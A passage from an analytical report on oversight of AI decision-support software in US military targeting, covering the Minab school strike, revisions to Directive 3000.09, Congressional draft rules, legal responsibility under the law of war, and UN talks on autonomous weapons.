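The funding gap is wider still. The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which buys drones and other uncrewed systems, started with $225 million, and the Pentagon has requested about $54 billion for it for 2027, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The same budget would give the group about 240 times its initial funding and shrink the office that tests such systems. These amounts show the Pentagon's priorities, but they don't precisely measure the neglect of testing, because Congress may change both figures and much of the $54 billion would buy hardware.

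### Whether the directive has changed

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) required Hegseth to update the directive within 90 days of 5 June and then review it every year. It also required agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but also to test their AI rigorously to ensure that it is reliable and controllable. Hegseth could comply by loosening the senior review, extending tests to targeting software, or both.

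The Pentagon appears to have missed the deadline. On 23 September, 20 days after the deadline, Wood and Hamilton were still using the 2023 text as their main example and treating revision as a proposal. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has since finished a new version, so there are no confirmed changes to assess.

Past experience suggests that a revision need not be drastic. According to the legal site Lawfare, some Pentagon leaders had read the 2012 directive as a barrier to developing any autonomous weapons, and the 2023 update was meant mainly to clarify the process. Michael Horowitz, the former official whose job was to prepare that update, told NOTUS that he is not very worried about another one because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons. But the military could still misjudge whether a weapon is reliable, especially when fewer people are testing it.

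### What Congress has proposed

The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the 2027 defence bill would write the senior review into law, so the Pentagon could no longer abolish it by editing a directive. Liang reports that the draft also describes some of what human judgement requires. Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene and take manual control, and the system would have to record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. The Pentagon would maintain a database of failures and near misses. The draft bans the use of AI to decide to launch a nuclear weapon but would still allow AI to help choose nuclear targets.

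The record-keeping rule could be the most useful one for investigators. After the strike in Iraq that killed the student Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a stored record of how the car became a target could have shown whether Maven had identified it. The rule would help in such cases only if it covered decision-support software as well as weapons.

According to NOTUS, the Senate draft would prohibit the military from using AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment". It doesn't specify what that requires, so an officer who approved a target after 20 seconds could claim to have complied.

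Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the House Armed Services Committee's plan to extend Directive 3000.09 to mission planning would be a "big change". The extension would bring the program that ranked the lorry under the directive. The House text otherwise leaves more to the Pentagon than the Senate text, which is more detailed about what the makers and users of such a program must do. A law that combined the two texts would be stronger than either.

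Neither draft had become law by early December 2026, and both chambers still had to agree on a single text. A requirement for human judgement seems likely to survive in some form, because it is already Pentagon policy. The Senate draft's provisions for target-selection records and an incident database seem less likely to survive, because the House committee preferred to leave such details to the Pentagon.

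In a letter to Hegseth on 12 June, Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat from Arizona, asked six questions about the revision of the directive and requested answers within two weeks (Gallego, 2026). He asked how the revised directive would prevent friendly fire caused by autonomous weapons or by the recommendations of decision-support software, which staff were responsible for reducing civilian harm from both, and whether the Autonomous Warfare Group had anyone dedicated to that work. He also asked whether enemies might provoke an accident to turn an ally against hosting US forces, and what the Pentagon tells allies about autonomous weapons on their territory. When NOTUS spoke to Gallego the week after he sent the letter, he had received no reply.

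The September hearing took place before the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan House body that holds hearings but does not write bills. The commission's notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists five witnesses, from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, the University of Massachusetts and the Institute for Innovative Governance, but none from the Pentagon. Oliverio reported that witnesses said human approval may not be enough to keep people in control, because AI leaves them less time to intervene. None of the witnesses could say how long reviewers at Central Command have. In November, Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn (2026), in *Questions for Congress*, were still proposing questions for lawmakers to ask defence officials about AI in targeting.

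### The case against waiting

The administration argues that AI protects US troops and makes strikes more precise, so delay also harms people. In his June order, Trump blames "undue bureaucracy" under earlier presidents for slowing adoption. CSIS adds that caution has its own risks when Russia is already fielding autonomous weapons in Ukraine and learning from each use. It also mentions the rescue of a two-person US crew shot down over Iran in April, which took 155 aircraft and would have been unnecessary if the downed aircraft had been uncrewed.

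Delays in approving air-defence software can lead to deaths. Suppose 40 attack drones a week fly at a base, and its crews stop 70 per cent of them with their current software. A new version would let them stop 85 per cent. If testers take eight weeks to approve it, 48 more drones get through. The directive partly accounts for this by exempting supervised defences against drones and missiles from the senior review. Their makers still have to test them, though, and eight weeks may be too long.

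The argument is much weaker for software that lists buildings to bomb. A warehouse will usually still be there after another week of testing, and an error could kill people nobody meant to attack. A rule that based the length of testing on the harm that delay or a mistake could cause would suit both cases better than a general order to hurry.

Officials also say that existing law and the chain of command are enough. One told NOTUS that responsibility for the lawful use of an AI tool rests with the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself". The official added that under Directive 3000.09 a human operator "has always been in the loop". The directive doesn't require a human in the loop, and it sets out how the Pentagon may approve weapons that select targets without an operator. In April, Trump said of lethal decisions, "I wouldn't allow AI to do it," Good Morning America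 reported.

A person should answer for each strike, but the commander responsible usually can't measure how often a model is wrong and depends on others to have done so. The Pentagon accepted this reasoning for autonomous weapons in 2012, when it added tests and a senior review even though the law of war and the chain of command already covered these weapons. Recommendation software may justify lighter rules because a person must agree to what it recommends, but that hardly justifies requiring no test at all.

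### Rules written for weapons

The clearest cause of the lag is that the directive applies the Pentagon's strictest checks to weapons, while much of target selection has moved into software used before anyone chooses a weapon.

CSIS proposes to redefine an autonomous weapon as any agent, including software, that can select and engage targets without further human intervention. This would cover a program that sends strike orders by itself, but not most of what forces are known to use now, because an officer who clicks "approve" counts as human intervention. The House committee's approach would reach further because it covers mission planning. It could also include much harmless software, such as a program that schedules tanker aircraft, so the Pentagon would have to sort tools by how much harm their errors can do.

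### Software that changes after its test

Fielded models improve when developers retrain them on recent data from the war, but Wood and Hamilton warn that testing a version can take longer than building the next one. Suppose a developer releases a new version every four weeks and a full test takes ten. When the results for version 1 arrive, crews have been using version 3 for two weeks. If the testers then start on version 3, they will finish as version 6 comes out.

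Results from before a model was retrained may not hold afterward, since small changes in the training data can alter its behaviour in ways that are hard to trace. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) adds that nobody can reliably predict how a trained model will behave in conditions unlike those it learned from. The problem applies to Maven. Contractors retrained its models overnight after Russia invaded Ukraine, and its developers made dozens of changes after the strike on the school in Minab.

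Some tests are fast enough to keep up with deployment. A computer can run each new version on thousands of stored images overnight, and the directive calls for automated testing whenever feasible. But measuring rare mistakes takes many examples. To be 95 per cent confident that a model mistakes fewer than one school in 100 for a military building, testers would have to show it about 300 schools without it making that mistake once. They would need to repeat this for every version, with schools that the developers had not used for training. Tests of how tired officers use the new version take even longer because officers have to take part.

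Wood and Hamilton suggest placing legal and operational advisers inside defence companies, so that evidence for the review builds up while engineers are still developing the system. Finding a flaw early would save the work of correcting it in every later version. The idea is sensible, though companies could ignore the advice, and the Pentagon would have to find the advisers.

### Secrecy

Outsiders have never been able to tell how well the senior review works. Human Rights Watch (2023) cites a 2019 report in which the Congressional Research Service said it knew of no weapon that had gone through the review, seven years after the process began. In January 2023 a Pentagon official told campaigners that he could not comment on individual weapons, and DefenseScoop (2023) got the same answer that September. No weapon may have needed the review, or several may have passed or failed it in secret.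 These possibilities call for very different reforms, and Congress is rewriting the rules without public evidence of which is true.

Secrecy is a weaker explanation for delays inside the Pentagon, where testers can have clearances. It mainly slows correction from outside, by lawmakers, courts and journalists. Trump's June order adds a classified annex, so the public won't be able to read part of the new policy either. Some details of a weapon's performance have to stay secret because an enemy could use them. But the Pentagon could publish the number of weapons that officials reviewed, approved and rejected each year, which would be far less useful to an enemy.

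### Too few people

The reported staff cuts are large, but the evidence for them is second-hand, and the Pentagon may have moved some of the work to other offices. Congress requires the Pentagon to have the Civilian Protection Center. An unnamed official said the administration wanted to close it but needed a change in the law, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*. If the 90 per cent figure is right, the law has kept the center open but has not prevented the loss of most of its staff.

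The cut at Central Command could slow assessments of civilian harm. The White House reported more than 13,000 targets struck in the first 38 days of the Iran war. If one strike in 50 led to a credible report of civilian harm, and each report took one person two working days to assess, the 260 reports would take 520 working days. Ten people could finish in about ten weeks, in time for commanders to change how they were choosing targets, while one person would need two years.

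The cuts probably affect learning more than any single decision to strike, since these staff mostly did not approve targets. They updated lists, advised planners and studied what had gone wrong. Without them, a fault in software or a database can last longer before anyone links it to several strikes. The smaller test office creates a similar risk before deployment. Under the directive, that office sets testing standards and decides when changed software needs more tests. The Senate draft would give it more duties, while the Pentagon's request would remove most of its funding.

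### Deadlines for adoption

The services had until September to adopt Maven. Trump's June order required standard methods for testing national-security AI within 120 days, by 3 October, so services that met their deadline would have finished adopting the software before the testing methods were due. The revised directive was due on 3 September, which would have left the services less than a month to apply it before their Maven deadline.

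The dates are documented, but their effect is an inference. Maven had been in use for years, its developers and users had tested it in many exercises, and no public source shows that a service skipped a particular test to meet the deadline. Deadlines still affect what people work on, because officers have to explain a missed adoption date to their superiors but may never have to explain a poorly tested update unless a strike goes wrong and investigators trace it to the software.

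The Pentagon's newest plans follow the same order. *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command because the system for buying weapons was not keeping pace with technology. The internal memo of 30 November sets a target for the command to start work by October 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). The Pentagon could also set deadlines for oversight, for example by requiring each service to show results from a realistic test with its own staff before extending Maven to another headquarters. Republican senator Mike Rounds told NOTUS that any AI policy may be out of date within six months. If he is right, the Pentagon needs permanent staff to keep revising the rules and repeating the tests, but it has been cutting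 jobs of this kind.

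## Legal responsibility and international rules

The law of war applies to attacks that begin with a machine's recommendation, and the Pentagon cannot waive it, though it can revise or waive its own directive. The main rules on attacks are in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. The United States, Israel and Iran never joined the protocol, but lawyers widely accept that its core rules on choosing targets are also customary law, which binds every state. Boothby (2026), in *The 28 February 2026 Minab School Attack*, applies those rules to all three countries.

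### Verifying a target when nobody can explain the output

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target. Feasible means practically possible in the circumstances, given the time, information and equipment available. It doesn't require attackers to explain how each piece of evidence was produced. For example, a patrol can't explain how a sniffer dog detects explosives, but it can check how often the dog has been right and search the bag the dog has picked out.

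Staff can treat software the same way. Suppose a model puts the warehouse beside the clinic at the top of its list, and nobody can explain why. An analyst can check the conclusion against recent images and the co-operative's delivery records. If that isn't possible, the analyst can look up how often the model has been right about similar buildings. The first check is better because it tests the conclusion about this target rather than the model's average accuracy. If the analyst can do neither, the model's output is only a lead, and staff should keep investigating or not attack the building.

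Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) takes the stricter view that people who cannot tell when an output is unreliable cannot meet their legal obligations. This is convincing when the output is all they have, but too broad when an analyst can confirm the rocket motors from a separate source. The briefing also points out that opacity has causes other than the model's inner workings, including classification, trade secrets, missing documents and a lack of training or time. Armed forces control most of these, so they can hardly cite them as reasons why verification was impossible.

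The duty to verify targets may also extend to the software. Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (2026) argues that commanders must assess both the target and the reliability of the AI systems that shape their information. That is sensible, but an officer on duty cannot audit a model. The article also cites a report to the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia on NATO's bombing campaign there, which said commanders should set up an effective system for collecting and evaluating information about targets. On that reading, much of the duty falls on the senior officers who choose and test the software months before a strike.

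Software that speeds up an attack also affects which precautions are feasible. Human Rights Watch argues that a force that creates time pressure by choosing a fast method cannot use that pressure to excuse missing checks. A commander could reply that speed has military value, since a launcher may escape and a surprise attack may save the attacker's own troops. This reply is reasonable for a launcher but rarely for a building, which cannot move.

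### What a reasonable commander may rely on

Lawyers judge an attack by what a reasonable commander would have concluded from the information available at the time, including anything the commander should have known. Woodcock and Dorsey explain in *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) that this standard gives commanders some discretion over what counts as a military objective, a feasible precaution or excessive harm. Software is one more source of information for that judgement. A commander can reasonably give a model's output some weight if they know the model performed well in similar terrain and have seen nothing that contradicts the output. If a clerk mentions that there is a clinic next to the target, the commander cannot reasonably ignore that information.

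Woodcock and Dorsey worry that fast software will lower the standard. If every headquarters approves targets within minutes, a commander who does the same will look reasonable, and more civilian deaths will be excused as honest mistakes. The risk is real because the standard depends partly on what other commanders do. But better tools can also raise the standard. Journalists identified the school in Minab from public sources, which Völkerrechtsblog treats as evidence that the military could have done so too. Central Command has since added software that flags such conflicts, so a commander who ignored it now would find it harder to argue that checking was not feasible.

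Lawyers also disagree about whether a reasonable mistake breaks the rule of distinction. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* treats the rule as objective, so an attack on a school breaches it whatever the attacker believed. The US position is that a reasonable belief held in good faith is enough to comply, on the grounds that commanders can act only on what they know. The dispute matters less than it seems, because failing to verify the target is a separate breach.

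### Why a score cannot settle proportionality

Software can estimate how many civilians a strike will kill and how many rockets it will destroy, but it cannot determine whether the deaths would be excessive unless someone first decides how many rockets justify one death. The law gives no such rate. Suppose a strike on a warehouse is likely to kill two civilians. If the building holds motors for 200 rockets and the enemy is firing at a crowded port, many commanders would approve the strike. If the enemy has already removed all but five motors, the same two deaths may well be excessive.

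Strikes with the same average toll can also differ in ways that matter. One strike might be almost certain to kill two night watchmen, while another has a 5 per cent chance of killing 40 people at a late vaccination session in the clinic and otherwise kills nobody. Both have an expected toll of two, so a program that ranks strikes by that number would treat them as equal. But a commander could remove the risk to the clinic by waiting until the session ended, and the duty of precautions would require this if waiting were feasible.

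The accuracy of the estimate also depends on how accurately the target is described. Just Security notes that an officer who believed the school in Minab was an unoccupied military building might have expected hardly any civilian harm. The strike would then have looked proportionate, and more careful calculation by the software would not have corrected the error.

Numbers can still help with the decision. Investigators can compare an officer's written estimate with the result, and numbers can help keep commanders who face similar facts from reaching wildly different answers. The danger is that commanders will treat a number as permission to strike, as with the limits on civilian deaths that Israeli officers described, because the decision is then largely made before anyone has looked at the particular target.

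### Precautions at Minab

The strike in Minab could have breached the duty of precautions even if nobody meant to hit a school. Several reported failures could each be a breach, though important facts are missing.

| Reported failure | Why it could be a breach | What outsiders don't know |
|---|---|---|
| Officers created coordinates from an outdated database entry | The building was fixed, and recent images or a web search would have raised doubts | Which images and other sources staff checked |
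| Commanders bypassed alerts about old intelligence | The alerts told them that someone should recheck the records | Who decided this, and whether an alert named this building |
| More than one missile hit the school | Anyone who learned of the mistake after the first hit had to stop the rest if possible | Whether anyone could see the site or redirect the missiles |

The last failure is the weakest basis for finding a breach. A teacher recalled two missiles less than a minute apart, which would have left almost no time to reassess.

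The law is harder to apply to the failure to correct the database. Article 57 addresses those who plan or decide on an attack, but an analyst noticed the change in 2019, years before the war. The more plausible breach is relying on the entry in 2026 without checking it. What senior officials knew about the database therefore matters. Woodcock and Dorsey cite a Sky documentary in which a former Defense Intelligence Agency analyst said that staff routinely warned their superiors about records that had gone years without review. Internal rules required a new check every three to five years, so the school's entry should have been checked about twice after the wall was built. This is one person's account, but if investigators confirm it, the agency's leaders knew that such mistakes were likely.

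AI could affect the legal analysis mainly through what Maven showed the staff. If Maven clearly showed how old the entry was, relying on the entry was less reasonable. If it made an old entry look like fresh intelligence, the officer has a better excuse, and the people who designed and approved the display have more to explain.

The US inquiry could answer many of these questions. *Yes, the Minab school case investigation is “complex”* (2026), a commentary on a Duke University site, argues that the case needs a thorough investigation and that choosing a general from outside Central Command to lead it makes the inquiry more independent. That independence is a good reason to take the findings seriously, but outsiders need to see them first. Just Security argues that credible allegations of serious violations trigger a duty to investigate, even before anyone confirms them.

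### The UN experts' finding

In September 2026, a fact-finding mission created by the UN Human Rights Council reported reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed war crimes in two strikes on 28 February. One was the strike in Minab. The other hit a sports centre in the town of Lamerd and killed 22 civilians, according to Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026). The mission's members are independent experts, not UN staff. The United States denies carrying out the Lamerd strike, according to Anzalone's *UN Report* (2026).

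The mission concluded that the United States had launched an indiscriminate attack in Minab, and found no evidence that anyone was using the school for military purposes. Reuters' *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026) quotes the mission's view that US forces struck while "aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object". The mission called this recklessness, which is more serious than negligence. Anzalone said the United States "intentionally targeted" the school building. Officers meant to hit that building, but a finding of recklessness does not mean they knew it was a school.

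UN investigative bodies usually use "reasonable grounds to believe" as their standard of proof, as the UN Fact-Finding Mission on Iran explained in an earlier report. This standard is lower than a criminal court's. The mission also did not have US replies to its questions or the results of the US inquiry, according to Opinio Juris' *The Iran IIFFM's Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (2026). The US government could have provided some of this missing information.

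Even critics of the war disagree with parts of the finding. The Opinio Juris article calls the war on Iran an act of aggression and accepts that US forces have committed war crimes in it, but calls this analysis unconvincing. Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission’s Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, thinks the mission could have said more to make its case. One difficulty is that "indiscriminate" normally describes an attack not directed at a specific military objective, and the missiles in Minab were aimed at one building. The mission's label is easiest to defend if an attacker who doesn't check what a building is cannot claim to have directed the attack at a military objective.

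Lawyers also disagree about whether recklessness is enough for a war crime. Just Security says that the Rome Statute, the treaty of the International Criminal Court, requires intent and knowledge. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* takes the broader view that a gross failure to verify a target can be evidence of intent, knowledge or recklessness, though it says a failure to take precautions is not itself a war crime. Just Security's analysis dates from March, when nobody in the chain of approval appeared to have known about the problem. July reports of bypassed alerts make recklessness more plausible.

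Recklessness depends on what the commander knew about the risk. Suppose a list contains 100 targets with overdue records, and past checks suggest that 2 per cent of such records are wrong. Each strike is 98 per cent likely to hit what the record describes, but there is an 87 per cent chance that at least one will hit something else. A commander who approves the whole list knows that a mistake is likely but not which strike will be wrong. Criminal law is poorly suited to this situation, because a court would normally ask what the commander knew about the building that was hit.

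According to Reuters, the mission said that US forces had relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. Other accounts describe only an outdated entry for a naval facility. Both could be true, but if planners had fresh intelligence about the site, their failure to notice a school there is harder to excuse.

On the public evidence, a breach of the duty to take precautions is very likely. A war crime is plausible, but proving one would require evidence of what particular people knew.

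### Who could be held responsible

In principle, the state is the easiest party to hold responsible, because it answers for what its armed forces do and nobody has to prove that an individual had a guilty mind. If the United States breached the law, it owes reparation, and the mission called for full compensation. The software does not change this, since US forces chose to use it. Obtaining compensation is difficult, however, because international courts generally need a state's consent to hear a case against it, and the Human Rights Council cannot force the United States to pay.

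A commander is criminally liable for ordering an attack with the required state of mind. The Minab target folder described a naval facility, so prosecutors would need evidence that the commander knew of the doubts about that description. Commanders can also be liable for crimes by their subordinates. Under the Rome Statute, it is enough that a military commander should have known of the crime. Just Security describes a stricter test, that the commander knew of the crime or consciously disregarded clear information about it, but the statute applies that test to civilian superiors. Both tests require that a subordinate committed a crime, so a chain of honest mistakes would not be enough. The International Criminal Court has no automatic jurisdiction, because neither the United States nor Iran has joined it.

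US military law includes an offence with a lower threshold. Under Article 92 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice, service members commit dereliction of duty if they wilfully or negligently fail to perform a duty they knew or should have known about. Just Security considers this the most realistic charge over the Minab strike because it doesn't require intent to hit a school. But prosecutors would have to tie the failure to a particular person, and the article covers only people in uniform, so it would not apply to a civilian analyst at the Defense Intelligence Agency.

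The same charge could apply to the operator who accepts the software's recommendation or enters the coordinates. An operator who skipped a required check of recent images would be open to that charge, but one who followed an order to approve each target in 20 seconds would have a much better defence, because the person who set the pace made a proper check impossible. Punishing only the operator in that case would leave the dangerous procedure in place.

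Legal advisers must give competent advice on the facts they have, and in Minab they may have had only the false database entry. A lawyer who knew that commanders had bypassed the alerts and still didn't object would have a weaker defense. But because advisers don't decide whether to strike, a prosecutor would still have to show that the lawyer's advice contributed to the attack.

Developers are the furthest from the strike. Human Rights Watch points to the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, under which companies should avoid contributing to abuses and take extra care in conflict zones. The principles are not legally binding, so a family in Minab could not sue under them. To convict a developer of helping to commit a war crime, prosecutors would generally have to show that the developer knew about the crime. A developer that cannot see how soldiers use its model on a classified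 network is unlikely to know. The case would be stronger against a developer that hid test results showing that its model often mistook schools for barracks.

### Whether AI opens a responsibility gap

The argument for a responsibility gap is that a machine cannot stand trial, and the people who relied on it may not be guilty either. If its output misled all of them, perhaps none had the knowledge that criminal law requires, and no one is criminally responsible for a terrible mistake. The usual reply is that people remain answerable for choosing the software, setting its threshold, deciding how long reviewers would have and approving the strike, even if they cannot explain the output.

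Blame for a strike doesn't guarantee that anyone is legally liable. Suppose a planner trusts the database, a lawyer trusts the planner's folder, and a commander trusts both of them and the software's ranking. Each may have acted reasonably on what they saw, even though the organisation as a whole was careless. Criminal law is much better suited to judging one person's decision than carelessness spread across an organisation.

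Targeting mistakes predate AI. In 1999 the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, reportedly after relying on an outdated map. Woodcock and Dorsey claim that AI makes legal responsibility harder to trace but doesn't remove it. With more software between the evidence and the decision, investigators find it harder to establish what each person saw or ignored.

The gap is therefore real in practice, but armed forces can narrow it. They could name one officer who must certify that a model is fit for a particular use, and another who must clear overdue records before a strike. Each would then have a definite duty, and failing to perform it could be dereliction. The software would also have to save what it showed each user. Lawfare argues that the Minab inquiry should examine whether Hegseth's cuts to the staff who worked to reduce civilian harm played a part. An inquiry limited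 to the people who handled the target would not examine those cuts.

### Legal review before software reaches a headquarters

Legal reviews under Article 36 of the protocol determine whether a new weapon would be illegal in some or all circumstances. A review of a bomb might cover its fragments and accuracy. Whether decision-support software needs a review depends on whether a program that only gives advice is a "means or method of warfare".

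Those who would exclude targeting software from legal weapons reviews can point out that a headquarters also uses maps, radios and spreadsheets, which lawyers do not review as weapons. But a program that determines which of forty buildings a commander sees first can affect civilians more than a change of bomb. Under the Red Cross's approach, the test is whether the software influences how forces use their weapons, which answers most of the objection about ordinary tools. This test would require a review of a target-ranking program but not of one that orders blankets.

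Völkerrechtsblog suggests that the dispute matters less for a particular strike because Article 57 separately requires precautions in choosing the means and methods of an attack. This duty could cover a commander's choice to rely on AI, but it applies at the last moment, when the commander has little chance to find out how the software performs. A review before deployment is more useful because testers can still look for failures.

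Lawyers reviewing the program that ranked the warehouse would probably not find that ranking buildings is always illegal, but they could set conditions on the program's use. For example, they might require staff to get new images of any building whose record is more than 90 days old, and bar them from using the program in cities until testers have tried it there. A later court or inquiry could also use these conditions as a clear standard. The value of the conditions would depend on the quality of the tests.

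### Two sets of UN talks

States are discussing new rules in two sets of talks, and the set that is further along does not cover most of the software reportedly used in Gaza and Iran.

| | Geneva weapons talks | UN exchanges on military AI |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Weapons that select and engage targets without human intervention | Military AI more widely, including software that recommends targets |
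| Basis | A convention on conventional weapons with 128 states parties | General Assembly resolution 80/58 |
| Stage | Experts will draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028 | Informal discussions in Geneva in June 2026 |
| Binding force | Left open | None planned from the discussions themselves |

The weapons talks ended on 21 November 2026 with a mandate to develop rules but no decision on whether they would be binding. About 100 countries wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Reuters' *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026). The campaign group Stop Killer Robots puts the number at 98, but includes states that are only open to negotiating a binding text.

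The United States preferred voluntary norms. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that Russia argued that existing law already governs autonomous weapons and that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns with states' defence interests. Most participating governments replied that the laws of war were not written with automated targeting decisions in mind. Russia's argument is partly right, since existing law already forbids attacking a school or failing to verify a target. But a treaty could specify how long an autonomous drone may search an area and which targets it may attack, which existing law does not.

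The convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 parties could block a binding agreement again in 2028. Some observers therefore suggest negotiating outside the UN framework, as states did to ban anti-personnel mines in 1997. That could produce stronger rules sooner, but probably without the countries that make the most advanced weapons.

The wider discussions have no comparable draft for states to accept or reject. In its briefing for the June exchanges, Human Rights Watch describes earlier political declarations on military AI as high-level and abstract. It argues that talk of "responsible" use can obscure duties states already have. It also says many governments treat rapid adoption of AI as a strategic necessity, which gives them little reason to welcome limits.

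### The case for separate rules on decision support

The Geneva talks leave a large gap because they focus on weapons that attack without human intervention. Rules for such weapons could cover the drone that Ukrainian investigators say chose its own target at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, but they would not cover the strike in Minab, where people approved the target and sent missiles to fixed coordinates.

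Adding decision support to the talks on autonomous weapons might close the gap, but it would give opponents more to dispute when participants already struggle to agree. The remedies also differ, since a treaty on those weapons can prohibit certain machines, whereas decision support mostly needs rules about testing, records and the people who use it.

If decision-support systems had a separate process, governments could describe a system as decision support to avoid the stricter rules on weapons. They could easily do this with software that sends strike orders unless a commander vetoes them in time. The two sets of rules would need a common boundary based on who makes the final decision, not on what the manufacturer calls the product.

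Human Rights Watch calls for an immediate moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions until states agree on safeguards such as reliable data, traceable outputs and meaningful human control. A moratorium would protect people from badly tested software while states negotiated. But the countries that rely most on such software are very unlikely to accept it, and outsiders could hardly check compliance inside a classified headquarters. A ban worded to cover all AI in targeting would also be a mistake if it stopped staff from using software to find schools and clinics missing from no-strike lists.

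Human Rights Watch's more modest proposal has a better chance of success. It calls for a process to agree on good practice for testing, legal review and investigation after attacks. States could start by testing a model with the people who will use it, showing the date of the last independent check on each target, and keeping records of what reviewers saw. None of these duties requires them to reveal how the model works. Such rules would be hard to enforce from outside, but allies already share software and intelligence, so a government could refuse to send target data to a partner that does not keep these records.
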